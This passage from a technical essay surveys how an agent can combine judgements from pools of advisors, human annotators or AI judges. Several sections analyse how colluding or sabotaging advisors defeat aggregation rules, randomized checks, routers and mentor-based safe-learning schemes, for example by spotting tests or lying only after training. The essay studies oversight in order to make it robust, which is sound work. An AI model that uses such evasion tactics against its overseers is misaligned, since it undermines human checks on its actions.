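In the fifth row, Anna alone says "safe". If the action is safe, these three replies have a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.072. If it is unsafe, the probability is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.063. The algorithm therefore rates the action as slightly more likely to be safe, despite the majority. Carla's "unsafe" is weak evidence because she rejects 40% of safe actions. She seldom approves an unsafe action, so a "safe" from her is strong evidence. When the agent recalculates the tables and repeats the expectation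 step, the probability that this action is safe rises to 66%.

Each round makes the observed replies more probable under the model, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Parisi, Strino and colleagues found in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) that the algorithm sometimes reached a poor solution when it started from the majority vote.

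Their alternative uses all the pairs of advisors at once. If the agent arranges the values of *c* in a square table, every entry off the diagonal is the product of two advisors' edges. These entries match those of a rank-one matrix whose leading eigenvector lists the edges up to a common factor. The agent can use the eigenvector's entries as voting weights. With asymmetric errors, the method uses the covariance of the votes and ranks advisors by the average of their accuracies on the two kinds of question. If the errors are independent, the ranking is certain to become correct as the number of questions grows.

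Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 advisors with accuracies between 30% and 80% answering 600 questions. The method ranked the best advisor first at least 80% of the time and in the top five more than 99% of the time.

### Easy and misleading questions

Both methods assume that an advisor's accuracy depends only on the true answer. Suppose half the questions are so easy that every advisor gets them right, and advisors are right 60% of the time on the rest. Their accuracy is 80%, but any two of them agree on 76% of questions, so the three-advisor formula gives an accuracy of 86%. The easy questions increase agreement but don't help distinguish better advisors from worse ones.

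GLAD, a model from 2009, replaces the error table with an ability score for each advisor and a difficulty score for each question. Agreement on an easy question is then weak evidence of an advisor's ability.

No such model can help with the misleading questions described earlier, on which honest advisors are right only 10% of the time instead of the usual 90%. Any two of them agree on 82% of questions of either kind, so the formula estimates each advisor's accuracy at 90%, although it is 80% overall. An agent that sees only votes cannot tell these advisors from ones who are 90% accurate on every question, because reversing the truth on the misleading questions does not change the votes.

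### Two advisors who copy each other

The three-advisor formula fails badly if two advisors collude. Suppose they always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time, while the third is honest and right 80% of the time. The colluders agree with the honest advisor on 56% of questions, so *c* is 1 for the colluding pair and 0.12 for the other two pairs. The formula then gives each colluder an edge of 1 and an accuracy of 100%. It gives the honest advisor an accuracy of 56%, which is its rate of agreement with the colluders. An agent that uses these figures as weights will follow the colluders every time.

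If the colluders always lie, the honest advisor agrees with them on only 20% of questions. The formula then gives the honest advisor an accuracy of 20%, and the agent will reverse that advisor's answers.

Larger pools offer some protection. Parisi and colleagues studied a *cartel* whose members all aim for the same false set of answers. If these answers are unrelated to the truth, the eigenvector method ignores the cartel in the long run, provided that the honest advisors' squared edges add up to more than the cartel members' squared edges, where the cartel members' edges are measured against the cartel's own answers. With 100 simulated advisors, 20 of them in a cartel, the method produced nearly perfect answers, while a majority vote did not.

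A few advisors who coordinate closely can be dangerous in a small pool. Five honest advisors with 80% accuracy each contribute 0.6² to the sum, for a total of 1.8. Two colluders who always give the same answer each contribute 1, for a total of 2, so the condition fails.

### Methods built for hostile advisors

In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) look for advisors whose votes are unusual. When advisors disagree on a question, each side receives one penalty point, split equally among its members. In a 5–2 vote, each member of the majority gets a fifth of a point and each dissenter gets half a point. The method treats advisors with high average penalties as suspect.

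Suppose two of seven advisors always vote for the wrong answer, and the five honest advisors are each right 80% of the time. The saboteurs average 0.36 penalty points per question and the honest advisors 0.25, so the method correctly flags the saboteurs. If three of the seven are saboteurs, they average 0.27 and the honest advisors 0.29. The honest advisors then look worse, even though they are the majority, because the saboteurs always vote together and share the penalty.

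A second version gives each side's whole point to one member and spreads these points as evenly as possible. This limits how many answers even sophisticated saboteurs can corrupt. But Jagabathula and colleagues proved that *k* such saboteurs can make themselves indistinguishable from *k* honest workers, so no method that uses only the votes can prevent all the damage. On five real datasets, removing up to ten suspicious workers improved the accuracy of standard methods by 9.8% on average.

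Kleindessner and Awasthi look for agreement that accuracy cannot explain. Two colluders who copy each other and are right 60% of the time agree on every question, whereas independent advisors with the same accuracy agree on 52%. But a colluder's agreement with an honest advisor still follows the usual formula if the honest advisor is equally accurate on every question. The algorithm assumes that a trio of advisors is honest, calculates everyone's accuracy from that trio, and repeats this with other trios, looking for a result in which enough advisors show no unexplained agreement.

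This works if at least n/2 + 2 of the *n* advisors are honest in this sense and better than chance. With 100 advisors, any two groups of 52 share at least four members. Three shared members are enough to determine all the accuracies, so two different solutions cannot both be right. The same reasoning applies to five honest advisors out of seven, because any two groups of five share at least three members. Kleindessner and Awasthi give an example with two contradictory solutions when exactly half the advisors are honest.

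The guarantee improves very slowly with more data. If the agent knows the agreement rates to within β, the estimated accuracies may be off by as much as a constant times β^(1/4). Making this limit ten times smaller takes about 100 million times as many questions.

Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, designed a method for pools in which many pairs of advisors have no questions in common. The algorithm estimates an advisor's edge once from each colleague, by dividing the pair's observed *c* by the colleague's estimated edge. It drops the *F* highest and *F* lowest of these estimates, averages the rest, and repeats this for every advisor until the results settle. The algorithm recovers the honest advisors' edges if each advisor shares questions with at most *F* hostile ones and the pool is well enough connected. Even if every pair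 shares questions, *F* must be less than a quarter of the pool.

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, note that these three methods all need an honest majority. Their own method divides the advisors into two groups by their patterns of agreement and uses one advisor known to be honest to identify the honest group. It can in principle work with a small honest minority, as long as the number of honest advisors is greater than the square of the number of possible answers. Yes-or-no questions therefore require at least five honest advisors.

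| Method | Most hostile advisors out of 7 | Most hostile advisors out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Jagabathula and colleagues | 3 at best, if honest advisors seldom err | 49 at best |
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | 2 | 48 |
| Ma and Olshevsky | 1 | 24 |
| Traganitis and Giannakis, with one trusted advisor | 2 | 95 |

The trusted advisor, like the few checked answers described earlier, can reveal an honest minority. The methods of Kleindessner and Awasthi and of Traganitis and Giannakis also assume that saboteurs don't see the honest advisors' answers. A saboteur who sees them can copy some to look independent and accurate.

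### Paying for informative answers

If advisors want money more than they want a particular outcome, the agent can try to pay them for honesty without learning the right answers. In *peer prediction*, the agent pays each advisor according to how its report relates to another advisor's.

The simplest scheme pays a dollar whenever two advisors agree. Suppose both have evidence that is right 80% of the time, and safe and unsafe actions are equally common. An advisor whose evidence points to "unsafe" expects an honest colleague to say "unsafe" 68% of the time, so it earns more by reporting honestly. But if 95% of actions are safe, the same advisor expects the colleague to say "safe" 70% of the time, so it earns more by saying "safe" despite its evidence.

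A better scheme treats each advisor's report as a forecast of its colleague's report. When 95% of actions are safe, a warning from one advisor raises the chance that the other will warn from 23% to 30%, while a report of "safe" lowers it to 21%. The agent rewards the advisor for the accuracy of that forecast, using a formula that gives the highest average reward for true probabilities. An advisor that expects its colleague to be honest then does best by being honest too.

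However, honesty is only one equilibrium. If everyone always says "safe", nobody gains by deviating, and everyone's forecasts are more accurate than under honesty. The advisors therefore earn more for reports that contain no information.

The agent can discourage this by paying advisors for agreeing on the same question and deducting the rate at which their answers match on different questions. When safe and unsafe actions are equally common, two honest advisors earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per question, and two who always say "safe" earn nothing. But advisors can still coordinate on something irrelevant, such as saying "safe" whenever a proposal has an even number of words. If half the proposals do, they earn 0.50 per question. These payments also don't deter a saboteur who values the bad outcome more than the money.

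Steinhardt and colleagues extend their results to peer prediction, including online classes in which students grade one another's work. Their method relies on the manager to make a few checks, which a group coordinating on uninformative answers would fail.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use several AI models as judges to score the output of other models, and few of the scored items have human ratings to check against. With ratings from 1 to 5, the Dawid–Skene model needs 20 probabilities for each judge, which is a lot to estimate from a few hundred items. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) reduces this to five numbers by using the order of the scale. One number measures how strongly a judge's ratings respond to quality, and four thresholds describe how lenient the judge is. The method also combines evidence across related criteria, such as the coherence and relevance of a summary.

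Ahn tested 100 random panels of five judges on three benchmarks and compared each panel's combined scores with human ratings using rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

| | Summaries, 50 items | Summaries, all 1,600 | Dialogue, 50 items | Translations, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.441 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.420 |
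| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.450 |

With 50 items, Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain average on all three benchmarks because its error tables were too unreliable. AGORA did slightly better than both. Ahn proves that the number of items AGORA needs to beat the average falls with the square of how much the judges differ in reliability, so the method helps most when they differ widely. Ahn also acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias all the judges share, and reweighting did little to correct such bias in Kohli's panel of nine judges.

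An agent with some labelled examples can get more out of weak judges, because the labels show whose votes it should reverse. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, used half of each benchmark to learn how far to trust each judge, then tested the resulting probabilities on the other half. On all four benchmarks, using only the five most accurate judges gave worse probabilities than using every judge, raising the average loss by 19% to 123%. Without the final correction of the probabilities, however, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy.

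### Preferences without a true answer

Huang and colleagues apply the Dawid–Skene model to the human preferences that developers use to train language models. Annotators say which of two responses is better or call it a tie. Standard methods train the language model to favour the winner of a 3–2 vote as strongly as the winner of a 5–0 vote. Huang and colleagues instead estimate each annotator's reliability, discard comparisons that the Dawid–Skene model classifies as ties, and give less weight to those on which reliable annotators disagree. On a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%.

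Training on the revised data usually produced better models. With one common training method, Llama-3-8B's win rate on a set of hard prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, though Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to annotators who had labelled very few comparisons, so they partly reflected a lack of data. The second dataset didn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list instead. They argue that the positions still differed systematically.

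This approach assumes that every comparison has a hidden true preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that an annotator may have no preference to report. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% of these to the annotator having no opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot.

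Such inconsistency can bias the combined ratings. In a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful than the others. Leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding these annotators would produce better models. They also found that personal characteristics hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen for it when recruiting.

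Models of this kind also treat sincere dissent as error. Asking someone the same question twice can help distinguish a firm minority view from no opinion, because someone with a firm view will usually repeat it. But repetition cannot reveal that two people understand the question differently. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will answer consistently, so the agent has to ask them what they meant.

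## Learning from partial, delayed or purchased feedback

Many agents get some feedback, but less than Hedge requires. They may see only the result of the action they chose, pay for each answer, wait a long time for it, or learn nothing when they decline to act. They can still weight advisors by track record, but their regret is usually higher. The table gives examples for 20 advisors and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

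| What the agent learns | Order of regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | √(T ln n) | 173 |
| Only the outcome of the chosen action, with K = 10 actions | √(KT ln n) | 547 |
| The m = 1,000 answers it pays for | T√(ln n / m) | 547 |
| Every answer, but D = 99 rounds late | √((D + 1)T ln n) | 1,731 |
| The answer only when it acts | √(T ln n) | 173 |

### Seeing only the outcome of the chosen action

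In 2002, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire proposed an algorithm called *Exp4* for an agent that sees only the result of the option it chose, as a doctor sees only the result of the treatment given. Suppose seven advisors have equal weights, and four recommend treatment A, two recommend B and one recommends C. The agent picks an advisor at random according to the weights and follows the advice, so it chooses B with probability 2/7.

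If B fails, the agent divides the loss of 1 by 2/7, the probability with which it chose B, and assigns the resulting loss of 3.5 to each of the two advisors who recommended B. It assigns the other advisors no loss. An advisor who recommends a failing treatment that the agent chooses with probability 2/7 receives a loss of 3.5 two sevenths of the time, which averages out to the true loss of 1. This correction is called *importance weighting*. The agent then updates the weights as Hedge does.

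*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) attributes the √(ln n) factor in the regret to learning which advisor is best, and the √K factor to the greater variability of the estimated losses.

Having many advisors adds little regret, because the agent learns from each outcome about every advisor who recommended the action it took. With 1,000 advisors, two actions and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives a regret of 372. If the agent learned only about the advisor it followed, regret could be of order √(nT), or about 3,160. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound that also falls as the advisors' recommendations become more alike. If the recommendations are always identical, the bound no longer grows with the number of rounds.

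### Paying for answers

In *label-efficient prediction*, the agent can learn the right answers to only *m* of *T* questions. It checks each question with probability *m*/*T* and divides the losses it sees by that probability. With 1,000 checks in 10,000 questions, each mistake it finds counts ten times.

With n advisors and m checks, the average regret per question is of order √(ln n / m), regardless of the number of questions. For 20 advisors and 1,000 checks, that is about 5.5 per hundred questions, whether there are ten thousand questions or ten million. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) proved in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* that average regret can approach zero even if the number of checks grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of questions.

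If each check counts as much as a mistake, the agent in this example does best to buy about 420 checks. The checks and the regret then add up to about 1,265. This total grows as T^(2/3), the rate that *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (Mitra and Gopalan, 2019) gives for problems where the learner must buy information.

The agent should decide at random whether to check, and only after the advisors have answered. If it checked every tenth question, a saboteur could tell the truth on those and lie on the other nine. If every question instead has a 10% chance of being checked, a saboteur who lies 20 times has only a 12% chance of avoiding a check on all of those lies. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, note that checking at random in this way is the best strategy in the worst case.

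Their own method saves checks in easier cases by concentrating on disagreements. If a share *x* of the total weight is on "safe", the agent checks with a probability of about

4x(1 − x).

The agent nearly always checks when the weight is evenly split, 36% of the time when the split is 90–10, and about 4% of the time when it is 99–1. The method keeps Hedge's regret bound. If the best advisor's error rate is at least 0.1 lower than any other advisor's, the agent needs on the order of 100,000 checks for a million questions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

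Under this method, the agent rarely checks a saboteur that holds 99% of the weight, but it counts each lie it finds about 25 times. However, the agent also seldom checks unanimous answers, because an error that every advisor makes adds nothing to regret. An agent that cares about being right, and not just about doing as well as its best advisor, should check some of those answers too.

Checking before acting helps more than checking afterwards, because the agent can still avoid the mistake. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) gives a regret bound of order T² ln n / k² for *k* such checks, if *k* is large enough. With 1,000 checks in the example, the bound is about 300, compared with 547 for checking afterwards.

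Consulting every advisor can also be impractical. *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer, 2013) showed that an agent can keep its regret over *T* rounds to the order of √((n/M)T ln n) while asking only *M* of its *n* advisors in each round. Asking 5 of 20 advisors instead of all 20 therefore doubles the bound.

### Results that arrive late

If every result arrives *D* rounds late, the agent can rotate through *D* + 1 separate copies of Hedge, so that each copy has the result of its previous question before its next turn. With a delay of 99 rounds, the first of the 100 copies handles questions 1, 101, 201 and so on. Over 10,000 questions with 20 advisors, each copy handles 100 questions and has a regret limit of 12.2. The total limit is 1,224, ten times the limit without a delay. According to *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* (2019), this growth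 rate is the best possible in the worst case.

Delayed feedback does less damage when outcomes are random than when an adversary chooses them. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) reports that in the random case, delay adds to regret instead of multiplying it.

When delays vary, the bound depends on their sum. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) points out that this bound can be too high. If only the first result is late but it arrives at the end, the sum is about *T*, which raises the bound by about 40%. The agent could instead ignore that one question, which would add at most one mistake.

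Until the first result arrives, the agent has only its starting weights, so a saboteur has as much influence as anyone else. A saboteur that later earns nearly all the weight is more dangerous. With a delay of 99 rounds, it can lie on 100 questions before the agent learns about the first lie. It can also tell the truth about a drug's immediate side effects and lie about those that take decades to appear. The agent can limit the damage by capping how much it stakes on any one advisor's answers while their results are unknown.

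### Learning only by acting

An agent that acts only on approval never finds out whether the actions it declined were safe. Computer scientists call this *apple tasting*, because someone who throws an apple away never learns whether it was rotten. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, whose users rarely look at the messages it hides.

This kind of feedback protects advisors who say no. Suppose Anna and Ben are honest, and Dan is a saboteur who rejects everything. The agent acts if the advisors in favor hold more than half of the total weight, and it halves an advisor's weight whenever it sees that the advisor was wrong.

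| Round | Action | Anna and Ben | Weight for | Weight against | Agent | Dan's weight afterwards | Dan's weight with full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Approve | 2 | 1 | Acts | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Approve | 1 | 1 | Declines | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Safe | Approve | 1 | 1 | Declines | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Reject | 0 | 2 | Declines | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Safe | Approve | 1 | 1 | Declines | 1 | 1/8 |

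Anna and Ben's mistake in round 1 halves their weights, so their combined weight only equals Dan's. From then on, Dan blocks every action, and the agent never sees any evidence that he is wrong. With full feedback, it would have started acting again in round 3.

An honest but overcautious advisor, such as Dan, keeps its weight in the same way. Dan's weight can fall only when the others overrule him. Under a unanimity rule they never can, so an advisor can avoid any recorded mistakes by rejecting everything.

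To escape this trap, the agent has to try some actions that it would otherwise decline. In the algorithm of Raman and colleagues, it acts with probability

(1 − η)a + η,

where *a* is the share of the weight in favor and η is √(ln n / 2T). With seven advisors and 10,000 rounds, η is about 1%, so the agent tries about 99 actions even if all seven advisors reject every one. It divides the losses it sees by the probability of acting, as in Exp4. If Dan has nearly all the weight and rejects a safe action that the others approve, a single trial of that action reduces his weight by about 63%.

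The algorithm's expected regret is at most 3√(T ln n), or about 418 in this example, compared with 99 for Hedge with full feedback. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) classifies apple tasting as an "easy" problem because regret grows only as √T.

But this regret gives the same weight to a harmful action and a missed opportunity. Suppose the advisors reject all 10,000 actions, 9,000 of which are dangerous. About 89 of the 99 trials then do harm. If a harmful action is 100 times as bad as missing a good one, these trials are as bad as missing 8,900 good actions. The agent would have done better never to act, because it would have missed only 1,000. It should look for a safer way to test rejections, such as a simulation, an independent inspection or, for a spam filter, an occasional look through the spam folder.

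Random trials also work better than predictable ones. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2024) describe a method without randomness that counts how often each advisor approved an action the agent declined. The agent eventually acts on approvals from advisors with high counts. If there are *n* advisors and *T* rounds, and the best advisor makes *k* mistakes, the agent makes on the order of √(T(k + ln n)) mistakes. With 10,000 advisors, 10,000 rounds and *k* = 100, this is about 1,045, compared with about 400 for random trials, ignoring constants.

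The agent can make fewer harmful trials if it can choose the order of the cases. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) shows how much this helps when one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. Suppose somebody repairs the shelf from the earlier example, whose weight limit is unknown, after any collapse. If the agent starts with the lightest object and works upwards, it makes at most one mistake, because after the first collapse it can decline everything heavier. But if any action might be the only safe one, testing one dangerous action reveals little about the rest, and the number of mistakes can still grow roughly as √T.

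### Choosing one expert for each question

In *learning to defer*, developers train a *router* to send each question either to an AI model or to one of several experts. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) state in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that the best rule is to choose the model or expert most likely to be right about that question. If the model is 70% sure of a diagnosis, and one doctor is right on 80% of similar scans and another on 65%, the router should send the scan to the first doctor.

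The router usually learns from past questions for which the developers know the right answer and what each expert said. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish training the model and the router together from training only the router. Counting errors directly gives a training algorithm too little guidance, so developers minimise a smoother measure of error instead. Mao and colleagues prove conditions under which minimising this measure also leads to the best routing.

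The choice of measure can affect which experts the router learns to use. Montreuil and colleagues found that one existing method rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right and lowers the scores of the others who were right. The router may then stop using an expert who specializes in rare cases. Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by estimating each expert's accuracy separately.

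Routing loses much of the protection of a pool of experts, because a single expert decides each question. A saboteur that answered correctly during training can lie later, and the other experts can't outvote it. Even with honest experts, routing can be less accurate than a majority vote if the experts are equally good and err independently.

In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) designed a router for experts who are not always available. Its only feedback is whether the option it chose was right. To keep learning, it sometimes picks an option at random, with a probability that starts at 50% and falls to 10% on the thousandth question and 1% on the millionth. The researchers tested a variant on 100,000 news articles, with three simulated experts who each knew two of four topics and guessed on the others. The experts' specialities and availability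 changed during the run, but the ones the router consulted were usually right.

Its regret grows as T^(2/3) under the paper's assumptions. Dang and colleagues also prove a rate of √T, but only when the available experts are nearly always wrong or too expensive, which makes deferring almost pointless. Both results assume that the questions and the experts' behaviour do not depend on the router's choices, so they do not cover a saboteur who reacts to those choices.

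"Adversarial robustness" has a narrower meaning in this field than protection against hostile experts. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who slightly alters the input so that the router picks the wrong expert. The experts' answers stay the same. The attacker might be working with an expert who earns a fee for each question. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, such attacks reduced a standard system's accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%. With a router trained to resist them, accuracy was 67.0% without an attack and 49.8% with one. That router would still trust an expert who gave good answers during training and started lying afterwards.

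### Rare disasters

Even with full feedback, an agent needs a long record to compare advisors that seldom fail. Suppose one advisor misses one dangerous action in 1,000 and another misses one in 10,000. If the agent tests each advisor on about 3,000 dangerous actions and rejects any that misses even one, it rejects the worse advisor 95% of the time, but it also rejects the better one 26% of the time. If it uses about 6,300 dangerous actions and allows up to two misses, it still rejects the worse advisor 95% of the time, but rejects the better one 3% of the time.

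If one action in 100 is dangerous, the agent needs about 630,000 actions to collect this evidence. If it checks only a tenth of them, it needs 6.3 million. An agent that follows the worse advisor for all 6,300 dangerous actions will suffer about six disasters.

Hedge's guarantee is even less informative here. Over 10,000 dangerous actions, its regret limit for two advisors is 59 mistakes, but the worse advisor makes only nine more mistakes than the better one. The limit falls below the difference between the advisors' mistake counts only after about 430,000 dangerous actions.

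The agent can learn faster, and without suffering real disasters, by inventing dangerous cases and asking the advisors about them. About 6,300 invented cases would be enough if the danger in them were as hard to recognise as in real ones. The advisors must also be unable to tell that the cases are tests, because a saboteur who can identify the tests will pass all of them.

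## Replacing a single mentor with a pool

An agent cannot learn by trying everything when a single mistake could be fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which on its own. A mentor who knows can show it. Three groups of researchers have proved that an agent with such a mentor can stay safe while asking for help less and less often. But each proof relies on a single mentor, and the guarantee can fail if that mentor is mistaken or hostile.

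### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter's agent considers many *world-models*, which are hypotheses about how its surroundings respond to its actions and what rewards follow. It updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best.

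The agent decides whether to defer by sampling a world-model and a guess about the mentor's behaviour according to their probabilities. It defers if these imply that the mentor would beat the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. It also defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, even if nobody has described the event to it.

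The proof imagines a doomed world-model, which matches the true one until the event occurs and gives zero reward ever after. Until then, every observation fits both models equally well, so no evidence can make the doomed model less probable relative to the true one. As long as the doomed model is among those the agent considers, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or defers. The probability that this protection ever fails is at most

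(1 − β)/w,

where *w* is the doomed model's starting probability. If *w* is 0.1%, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β of 99.999%.

The theorem does not cover actions that the mentor chooses. The performance results require only that the mentor's policy (its rule for choosing actions) be one the agent considers possible. Avoiding a catastrophe also requires a mentor who will not cause one. The agent defers when all its own plans look potentially ruinous, so a hostile mentor can wait for that moment and cause a catastrophe. That catastrophe is then no longer unprecedented, and the theorem does not rule out the agent causing it again.

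Making the agent more pessimistic does not solve this. Cohen and Hutter expect a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it starts to act for itself, so the mentor would make more of the decisions. Their agent is also impossible to compute in practice unless its set of world-models is very simple.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use world-models. It scores each step by the probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiplies the scores, so an agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

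The paper first shows that an agent that asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps will in some cases almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the agent can be guaranteed to have both its total regret and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero as the number of steps grows.

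The agent predicts what the mentor would do. If the mentor has already given that answer in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent acts on its prediction, and otherwise it asks the mentor. This relies on *local generalization*, the assumption that the harm from reusing the mentor's answer grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also applies to a 3.1 mm spot.

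In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to agents that seek reward as well as safety and whose actions affect which situations they meet next. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the number of questions over *T* steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, an agent that takes a million steps asks on 3% of them if *n* is 1 and on 53% if *n* is 10.

The mentor need not be optimal but must follow one fixed policy. Since the agent never sees how safe its actions were, it cannot discover that its mentor is bad. If the mentor is hostile, the agent learns to imitate it, and its regret is low because both do equally badly. A mentor's occasional mistakes can also spread to similar cases. If the mentor wrongly dismisses a 3 mm spot, the agent may dismiss a 3.1 mm spot without asking, even though the mentor would have judged that one correctly.

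### Taking only actions the advisor might take

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes an advisor who never enters a *trap*, a situation that permanently lowers what the agent can achieve. The advisor must also choose an optimal action with probability above some ε, which can be small. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor.

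From time to time, the agent draws a hypothesis at random and starts following the best plan under it. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it has not yet discarded allows that the advisor might take that action. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent lets the advisor choose. Planning 10,000 times further ahead multiplies the bound on the number of delegations by only ten, and the bound also rises as ε falls.

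This advisor may choose badly most of the time, as long as it never makes a fatal choice. But even a one-in-a-million chance of entering a trap invalidates the proof. The agent treats any action the advisor might take, however unlikely, as safe, so it could take the fatal action itself if it looked worthwhile.

### Treating the pool as one mentor

A pool and its aggregation rule can together take the mentor's place. If each member follows a fixed policy and the rule never changes, the pool's combined answers also form a fixed policy. A single-mentor theorem applies if this combined policy meets its conditions. The benchmark for the agent's performance is then the pool's combined advice, even when the other members outvote an honest one.

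A pool can easily meet Cohen and Hutter's condition on the mentor. The agent can include every combination of the members' possible policies in the set it considers, and that set remains countable, as the theorem requires. Cohen and Hutter also allow the mentor's policy to depend on everything that has happened so far, so the pool can weight its members by their track records. Weights that change over time would violate Plaut and colleagues' condition that the mentor's policy be fixed.

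A pool that votes on yes-or-no questions satisfies local generalization if every member does. If the pool's answer differs between two similar situations, at least one member's answer must differ too. Because that member satisfies the condition, the two answers must be almost equally safe, so reusing the wrong one does little harm. This argument can fail if a saboteur has the deciding vote. It can also fail with three or more options, because the winner can change when a member switches from one losing option to another.

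Whether a pool meets Kosoy's conditions depends on the threshold. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule with a harmless default action, the pool never enters a trap if at least n − k + 1 members never choose one. The pool must also choose an optimal action with some probability, and under unanimity a single saboteur can reduce that probability to zero unless the default is itself optimal. Even without a saboteur, if seven independent members each choose the optimal action 10% of the time, the probability that they all choose it is one in ten million.

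It also matters whether the pool chooses actions or only approves the agent's proposals. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that it would never have carried out itself. For example, a surgeon who operates safely may still miss the flaw in a machine's unfamiliar plan. An agent that asks the pool to approve its plans therefore needs better judges than an agent that asks its mentors what they would do.

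### Errors add up

Suppose the pessimistic agent consults the pool *Q* times, and each time the pool has a probability of at most *q* of choosing a catastrophic action. The total probability of catastrophe is then at most

(1 − β)/w + Qq.

The first term is the agent's own risk, and the second is the pool's. Adding the risks of separate queries gives a valid upper limit even if the errors are correlated.

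With seven honest, independent advisors who are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is wrong on 3.3% of questions. Over 100 independent questions, the chance of at least one error is 96.6%. Reducing that chance to 1% requires an error rate of about one in 10,000 questions, which takes 31 such advisors. If the advisors' errors are as correlated as those of many AI models, a majority vote cannot reach that rate however many advisors there are.

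A higher threshold reduces the risk without adding advisors. The table shows what happens when the agent proposes 100 bad actions and takes a harmless default action whenever the answer is "no". The two saboteurs approve every bad action and reject every good one.

| Approvals needed out of 7 | Good actions approved, all honest | Chance that at least one of 100 bad actions passes, all honest | Good actions approved, two saboteurs | Chance that at least one of 100 bad actions passes, two saboteurs |
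|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.7% | 96.6% | 73.7% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 37.4% | 32.8% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 57.7% | 3.6% | 0% | 49.0% |
| 7 | 21.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 3.1% |

Only unanimity among honest advisors meets the 1% target. How much its caution reduces performance depends on what the agent learns from. Cohen and Hutter's agent sees its rewards and can learn to do better than its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, and the agent learns to favour the more rewarding one. Plaut and colleagues' agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so if the pool usually declines, the agent will learn to decline too.

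### Why asking less often helps

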